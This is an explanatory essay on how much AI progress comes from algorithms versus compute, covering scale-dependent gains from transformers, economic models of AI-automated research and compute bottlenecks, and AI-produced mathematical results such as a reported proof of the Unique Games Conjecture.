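Retraining could provide better evidence. Researchers would train LSTMs, state-space models and transformers on the same web text, with equal effort spent on tuning each, at several levels of compute. If a rival needs g times as much compute as the transformer for the same performance, and the compute developers can afford doubles every T years, then relying on the rival would delay a given result by roughly

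T × log₂ g years.

With T = 1, a rival that needs four times the compute causes a two-year delay, and one that needs 64 times causes a six-year delay. If g stays at four at every model size, Morris is nearly right that the choice of architecture hardly mattered. If g grows with scale, so does the delay, and eventually the rival becomes too expensive to use at all.

The choice of rival would affect the answer, much as the choice of ancestor affects an algorithm's age. MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* found that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. The 1997 LSTM would be too weak a rival, because researchers without the transformer would have kept improving recurrent networks. A state-space model from the 2020s would be too strong, because its designers could learn from years of work on transformers.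 A fair rival would be the best LSTM or convolutional network that people could have built by about 2020 without the transformer, and choosing one takes some guesswork.

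## Experiments that separate new algorithms from more compute

Researchers can avoid inferring causes from dates by retraining a network and changing one ingredient at a time.

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy reproduced LeCun's 1989 digit recogniser. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's group trained it for three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop trained his copy in about 90 seconds. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank some from a later collection. He also guessed a few details the 1989 paper left out. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

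Karpathy then added later ideas one after another while keeping the same images. A loss function designed for choosing among categories removed every mistake on the training images but left 87 on the test images. A newer learning algorithm, AdamW, cut the test mistakes to 72, and shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more variety, cut them to 43. Dropout and a simpler type of unit, both of which AlexNet had used, cut them to 32. Separately, he tried the 1989 methods with about seven times as many images, then combined the larger dataset with the later ideas.

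| Test mistakes | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

The later ideas removed 50 mistakes with the small dataset but only 30 with the large one. The ideas and the larger dataset together removed 58. The ideas account for 86 per cent of that reduction if they are added first, and 52 per cent if the data are added first.

The later methods needed almost four times as much training, so Karpathy did not hold compute quite fixed. But he checked that more training did little for the 1989 methods, so the later ideas made the extra training useful. He also found that some later ideas did not help a network this small. A miniature transformer for images couldn't match the convolutional network, and he thought techniques such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, matter only in much larger models.

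He concluded that, in 1989, he would soon have needed a bigger computer. He went further in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, writing that computing infrastructure and software had limited the field for decades. He gave most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who improved chips, storage and software, and saw "no single big eureka moment" in the story. His experiment is compatible with that view but doesn't test it, because he never trained a much larger network with the 1989 methods. He also had the advantage of knowing which ideas from the next 33 years had worked.

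### Measuring an idea in units of compute

Researchers compare ideas with compute by measuring how much compute an idea saves. If an old algorithm needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Counting mistakes is a poor way to make the comparison, because the last few mistakes are usually harder to remove than the first.

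*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function, f(C), because it may change with the amount of compute, C. If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach a given performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C).

For language models, performance usually means loss, which is lower when a model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. Some loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder, called the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose it is a·C^(−α) for the old algorithm and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The two perform equally when

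a·C^(−α) = b·(C ÷ f)^(−β).

Dividing both sides by b and raising them to the power 1/β gives

(a/b)^(1/β)·C^(−α/β) = f ÷ C,

and multiplying by C gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. With both at 0.1, for example, an idea that lowers the reducible loss by 7 per cent always gives a gain of about 2. If β is larger than α, the new algorithm's loss falls more steeply and the gain grows with compute.

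In an invented example, C is compute in units of 10¹⁵ operations, and the reducible loss is 4·C^(−0.08) for the old algorithm and 4·C^(−0.10) for the new one. The gain is then f(C) = C^0.2. At 10¹⁵ operations the gain is 1, so switching algorithms makes no difference. At 10²⁰ it is 10, and at 10²⁵ it is 100, even though the new algorithm has not changed. Below 10¹⁵ operations the new algorithm is worse, so a researcher who could run only small tests would reject it.

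### The 22,000-fold estimate

The claim that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of weights, the amount of training data and the date of publication. The date stands in for better algorithms, though it also picks up improvements in data quality. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months, and that the total gain over the nine years from 2014 was about 22,000-fold. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period.

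Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They had not observed a gain of even 10,000, and they warned that some innovations might help only large models while others might stop helping as models grew. Their preferred formula, however, treats a year's progress as the same saving at every scale. Versions in which the slopes of the curves changed over time fitted the data about as well. Their data therefore can't distinguish a steady supply of new ideas from a few ideas that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

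Other analyses of published models have the same problem. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for reaching 60 per cent accuracy, but 0.67 months for reaching 88 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, but its data covered too narrow a range of compute to test whether the gains depended on scale.

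Selection is also a problem, because developers with better algorithms may choose different amounts of data. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill pointed out that Ho and colleagues' formula gives extra data a much smaller effect than it has in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. A first correction makes estimated progress about nine times slower. If that applied to the whole trend, the 22,000 would shrink to about 3. This calculation is rough, but it is a good reason to prefer experiments, in which the researcher decides how much compute and data each algorithm gets.

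### What Gundlach and colleagues found

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million weights, trained on web text. They replaced one recent technique at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest effect came from the placement of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The network needed 1.87 times as much compute when this step came after each block of calculations instead of before it. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent multiplied the compute needed by 1.67. An older way of marking each word's position multiplied it by 1.44, and an older function inside the units by 1.17. Different schedules for changing the step size during training changed it by less than 5 per cent.

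These gains did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four of the techniques together, to approximate the 2017 transformer, the total gain was only 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing techniques one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed to progress. Even the full change from an LSTM, the recurrent network from 1997, to a modern transformer produced a gain of only 7.9 at this loss.

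They took estimates from other studies for improvements they couldn't easily test. These were about 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total was

7.9 × 3 × 1.6 × 2 ≈ 76,

which is nearly three hundred times smaller than 22,000.

They then trained each kind of network at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. In the notation above, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the change in the exponent came from replacing the LSTM, and little came from the techniques added since 2017. As the researchers lowered the loss target, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29. The formula makes f(C) proportional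 to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or roughly C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between network size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a bigger network. Under their rule, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 2.8 times the weights and 3.5 times the data would work better, and they used their approach to train the Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas, without training any models. The gain was a factor of about 3.7 by 2023, and it grows with compute because the two rules lead to increasingly different models.

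To reconstruct the historical total, the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for leading models in 2023. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, 3.7-fold from the new rule for allocating compute, and 2.6-fold from all the changes that did not depend on scale. Their product is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88 per cent of the logarithm of the total, and the transformer alone made up 72 per cent. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms had improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

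Gundlach and colleagues say their reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. However, they measure that gain from 2012, while Ho and colleagues measured it from 2014. If the compute required halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be over 90,000-fold, so the reconstruction explains less of the estimated trend than it appears to.

### Small models and long extrapolation

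The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. Beam, which Reflection AI released in 2026, has 501 billion, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The experiments used up to roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ operations to reach the point where the gain is 29, about ten times what the largest LSTM in the study used.

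A small error in the slopes becomes very large over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold those losses fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is more secure than any of these totals, because it held in every case they tried.

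The result also depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs. They searched for good learning rates in a similar way for both designs, and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one they used, but better settings could still exist. For example, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was hopeless for transformers, until somebody got it to work with very small batches of examples.

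Careful tuning can shrink other differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that such differences can almost disappear in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper therefore compares designs using 64 trained models with up to 8 billion weights. Gundlach and colleagues' gap may be partly a result of tuning, or some real differences may appear only in larger models.

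Another limitation is that Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens. This probably works against the transformer, because attention is most useful for connecting words that are far apart. Longer passages might have given it a bigger lead.

The first version of the study, discussed in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by the research organisation Forethought, extrapolated a gain over the LSTM of about 91-fold at the compute used for the first transformers. An earlier result, which Ho and colleagues cite, provides a rough check at a realistic scale. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown compared a 2017 transformer with a recurrent translation system from 2014 and found a 61-fold gain. The tasks and the older networks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes a gain of that size in 2017 more believable. Ho and colleagues' own statistical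 estimate was 7.2-fold, from a formula that gives the transformer the same advantage in loss at every size.

### Replies from 2026

Forethought thinks the study may understate the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two estimates that grow with compute, one of 7 at 10²² operations and another of 20 at 10²⁰. Forethought also used numbers from the study's first version to compare progress with and without growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, the gain at the frontier was 21,400, which means the required compute halved about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain was 155, which means it halved about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from replacing the LSTM.

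Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, is a more sceptical reply. He accepts that scale-dependence probably explains a lot of the measured gain, and that earlier estimates, including his own, mostly ignored it. But he calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic and thinks better data are the other main explanation. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, including gains from training after the main run. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, and he doubts that their architectures differ enough to explain this. Models have also improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, and innovations that depend on scale can't easily explain that improvement.

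Part of the apparent gain from data comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger BERT model's performance while using 3 per cent of the compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed for its own training.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the results of Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so replacing the LSTM can't explain any of the reduction, and its loss is a modest target, so gains that appear only at the frontier can explain little of it. The techniques that Gundlach and colleagues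 reverted had a combined gain of 1.33. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out most work on data, which may explain some of the difference, but 700 is still far more than their ablations suggest.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that newer designs and newer text together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year from 2019 to 2025. Multiplying the separate yearly gains, 1.24 for designs and 1.51 for text, would give 1.87, so these gains also overlapped, though less than those in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. If most architectural progress came from adopting the transformer, we would expect small gains from newer designs since 2019, but these runs were also small.

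Together these results make it likely that some important gains, including the transformer's, depend on scale. They don't establish how large the transformer's gain is at today's scales. To find out, researchers would have to train equally well-tuned LSTMs and transformers with 10²⁰ or 10²¹ operations, which would cost much less than training a leading model.

### Why the credit has no fixed division

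In Karpathy's network, the share of credit for ideas depended on whether they or the data came first. Ho and colleagues handled the same problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Karpathy's ideas removed 50 mistakes when they came first and 30 when they came second, so on average they account for 40 of the 58 mistakes removed, or 69 per cent. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to compute and data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Averaging gives a definite answer, but it weights every order equally, including orders that could never have happened.

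When an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale, logarithms give a consistent way to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, and developers use 10,000 times as much compute. Effective compute grows by a factor of a million, whichever change comes first. In base-10 logarithms, the algorithms contribute 2 and the compute 4, so the algorithms' share is a third. Ho and colleagues used this reasoning to attribute slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute to actual compute.

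This doesn't work if the gain depends on scale. Take the invented algorithms from earlier, and suppose a laboratory starts with the old one at 10¹⁵ operations. The two perform equally there, so switching to the new one alone gains nothing. Raising compute to 10²⁰ operations is a 100,000-fold increase. Doing both reaches a loss that the old algorithm could match only with about 1.8 million times the original compute. The additional factor of 18 required both the new algorithm and the extra compute, but it seems to come from whichever change the laboratory made last. No further experiment could settle which change deserves the credit, because the measurements would be the same either way.

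Cunningham and colleagues conclude from Gundlach and colleagues' results that the usual model, which simply multiplies algorithmic efficiency by compute, is wrong. They offer an extreme alternative in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the level of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. With A = 3 and T = 2, capability is 2 × 2 = 4. Doubling A to 6 leaves it at 4, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 4 instead raises it to 3 × 4 = 12. Real systems are surely less rigid, but the formula shows how an idea can be essential at one scale and worthless at another.

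We can still use the measurements to answer narrower questions, such as what would have happened without a certain idea. If the gain of 352 is right, an LSTM trained with 2023's compute would have performed as well as a transformer trained with 352 times less. That is about 8.5 doublings, and Ho and colleagues put the doubling time of compute at roughly six months, so developers who still used LSTMs in 2023 would have been about four years behind. The same calculation with a gain of 7.9 gives a year and a half. The transformer gave a larger gain in 2023 because people had built more processors, which a list of inventions and their dates would not show.

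More compute also helps researchers recognise which ideas are good. Reflection AI tests each change to its training recipe on a series of progressively larger models, because a gain in one small model may not hold in larger ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers are less likely to notice when they reject an idea that would have worked at large scale, because few people run a large test of an idea that failed a small one. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would soon have discovered the transformer even if nobody had in 2017. If so, large computers can reveal the merits of some algorithms, much as the telescope provided evidence for Copernicus's system.

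## Economic models of research done by AI

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but they own enough processors to run far more artificial ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That comes to

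10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers,

give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

AI could contribute to research in three ways. It could propose ideas, such as architectures, learning rules or explanations, as a human researcher does. It could make tools for others to use, by designing chips, writing software or building datasets. A trained model could also be a tool itself, doing something in other people's research that no earlier tool could do, as pretrained models did in the development of reasoning models.

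If ideas are scarce, a large AI workforce should produce new paradigms quickly with the processors it already has. If tools are scarce, progress should be only as fast as laboratories can get chips and collect data, however many AI researchers they have, unless those researchers can also make the missing tools. Some tools take much longer to make than others. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes AI that improves software from AI that designs better chips and AI that, with robots, builds more of them. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, but better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

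### Compute and labour

Economists describe the problem with a research production function, which gives the amount of effective research effort, F, from its inputs. Here K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. With equal weights, a common version is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

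Suppose K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 2L/(1 + L), so effort rises from 1 to 1.998, and no amount of labour can double it. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL), and effort rises about 32-fold. At σ = 2, it rises about 266-fold. Whenever σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which in this example is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The example assumes compute and labour are equally scarce at the start. If the laboratory instead starts with K = 10 and L = 1, the same thousandfold rise in labour at σ = 0.5 raises effort about elevenfold. A low elasticity therefore limits the gain from added labour less in a laboratory that has plenty of processors and too few researchers.

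Ideas may also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this by writing the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms mean more AI labour, and progress might accelerate without new hardware. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so the acceleration can continue only if φ is above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, and earlier estimates suggest that it might.

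### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

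Their second version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as a laboratory's main training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

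The two results differ because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys ten times as many operations as before, but a frontier training run needs a hundred times as many. Each operation then costs a tenth as much, but a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. In the first version, laboratories bought more of an input that was getting cheaper, while in the second they kept running experiments that were becoming more expensive, even relative to wages.

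The data on research compute are too poor to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. As they acknowledge, this practically assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps to explain why the fit is so close. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

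The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. But in the equal-weights example with an elasticity of 0.89, the ceiling is more than 300 times the starting effort, so the bottleneck would take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

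*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Adding human labour to the model shrinks this reduction only slightly, from 50 to about 45 per cent.

### How much compute past ideas needed

Past innovations offer more direct evidence on whether ideas need large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, and estimates the compute behind all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. For the transformer, the estimate is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Its inventors used eight GPUs that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, a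 processor that laboratories adopted later.

Nine of the 36 improvements were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could test them with almost no operations and without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many processors at once. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s.

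Leaving out the nine, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so these experiments became smaller relative to the frontier. This is evidence against the idea that useful research always needs near-frontier experiments.

But Barnett counted only published successes. If each one followed twenty failures, the search used far more compute than the final paper shows. He also left out later work that confirmed an improvement in larger models, and he gave a minor speed-up the same weight as the transformer. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate, which fits the evidence that some gains depend on scale.

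### Forethought's replies

The usual argument for a compute bottleneck uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) estimated in other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, that value would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace, however many researchers joined. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to distrust the comparison. Economists typically measured the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but an AI workforce could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead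 of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have plenty of. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Its best reply comes from the history of AI. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. If such experiments and labour were perfect complements, extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. But there may have been some slowing that the measured rate of progress doesn't show, because part of that progress came from existing algorithms becoming more valuable as compute grew.

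Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate is largely a judgement about what unlimited researchers could achieve with today's processors, for example by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. At 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the present pace, so compute would become a serious constraint only late in an acceleration. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. This wide range seems reasonable given how little anyone has measured.

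### Whether progress would sustain itself

Even without a compute bottleneck, each improvement has to expand the AI workforce enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Chan and colleagues express this as a return to research effort, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. They use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates come from a period when compute was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have required more processors.

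These calculations treat AI labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in such a model enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become capable of more tasks, or the work left to humans will limit the pace of research. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, because the same processors have to cover a growing list of tasks. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49 per cent of simulations, and slow growth in efficiency was the more common obstacle. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

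Cunningham and colleagues offer a threshold that an AI company could check. They use an index of model capabilities that rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. On their other assumptions, progress sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if its engineers became four times as productive over that period, as a survey of them suggested, the gain per point would be

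4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

### A cheaper paradigm or a shortage of practice

All these estimates are based on the current approach to AI. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends an older scenario, which it calls "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months. According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau and be succeeded by a more brain-like design. This design would use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out.

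The human brain is the best evidence for this view. People learn physics without a data centre, so it must be possible to learn it with few resources. If AI is missing an idea for how to do this, elasticities measured at companies that build language models may be irrelevant, because a new paradigm could have a different production function.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would probably have found such a method already. Simple inventions sometimes arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did, but rarely when the potential profit is enormous. New methods also tend to work badly at first, which favours teams with enough compute to make a crude version useful. The brain shows that a method that needs little compute exists, but finding one may take far more, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

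In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field, because AI systems get good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record how anyone did it, which Reed compares to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A learning algorithm that needs fewer examples would not help in fields that have none. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

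AI researchers might try to simulate the missing practice, as AlphaZero did by playing itself, but Reed replies that they would have no reliable way to tell whether they were improving. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Other data depend on what customers and competitors will do, so they don't exist until somebody offers a product. Superintelligence would therefore come only after companies were using AI throughout the economy.

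Reed admits that this is partly a guess. His argument is convincing for negotiation or running a company, but much weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. People also learn unfamiliar jobs with fairly little practice, and an AI system that could do the same would need much less data from each field. Reed doubts that researchers could develop that ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. In effect, he predicts a shortage of tools, because faster thinking can't supply records of real work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar outcome, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work.

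### More of a tool and new kinds of tool

In these models, doubling compute (K) means having twice as much of the same kind, whereas Galison and Dyson wrote about new kinds of instrument. More naked-eye astronomers, or more of the instruments they already had, would not have revealed Jupiter's moons. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, whether high or low, would therefore not settle whether Dyson was right.

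A new kind of tool would change the production function itself. Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments includes a multiplier for extrapolation, which they hold constant. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-sized run from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate reliably from runs a millionth of the size, the number of experiments would rise another thousandfold on the same processors. AI would then have overcome the compute bottleneck by making a tool, even if σ were still zero.

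The economic models also mostly count AI as labour, which fits AI that generates ideas better than AI used as an instrument. A trained model that accurately predicted the outcome of experiments would not count as more labour or more compute in the usual sense, though it could reduce the need for both.

The measure of algorithms, A, has a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms" as software advances, along with better synthetic data and more efficient training. In a model with a single A, a new paradigm differs from faster code only in the size of the gain. The formula could describe much of normal science without showing when researchers would change the field's basic concepts.

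Treating all algorithms as one quantity can also make an acceleration look more durable than it is. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt". They also think AI systems might make steady progress on benchmarks while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments.

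Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The randomised experiment would give a much better estimate of σ for current methods. However, if a team invented a new kind of research tool halfway through, the estimate would no longer describe how that team worked.

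## What AI systems have produced as researchers

Proving a theorem doesn't require a telescope or a new dataset, so mathematics is a good place to look for ideas that came from AI systems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its models had produced. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a list of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. Take three unknowns that can each be 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic that wraps round so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and z − x = 1 can all hold, for example with x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0. If the last one changes to z − x = 0, the three can't all hold, because the left-hand sides always add up to 0 and the right-hand sides now add up to 2.

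Trying each value for one unknown and following the consequences is an easy way to find out whether all the constraints on a list can hold together. But Khot's conjecture implies that, if the unknowns have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold from lists in which no more than 1 per cent can. An efficient method for doing this would also solve a huge class of other problems that seem to have no efficient solution.

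Proofs in this area usually rely on an error-correcting code, a redundant way of writing a value that lets a checker catch most cheating by reading only a few digits. The standard one, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. With three possible values there are 2³ = 8 such questions, and with twenty there are about a million. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages about OpenAI's proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards such a proof. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the long code or its shorter variant. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean accepts.

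This is good evidence that an AI system can produce a new idea. Applying the timing test here means dating both a tool and an idea. The conjecture had been open for 24 years, and the tool, a model able to find the solution, arrived just before it was solved. But the proof also required an idea, something like the new code, and the model supplied that too.

Other people might have proved the conjecture, although nobody knows how long they would have taken. On 11 September friends warned Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, that OpenAI might soon publish a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists then rushed out a milestone result of their own. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code than the new one.

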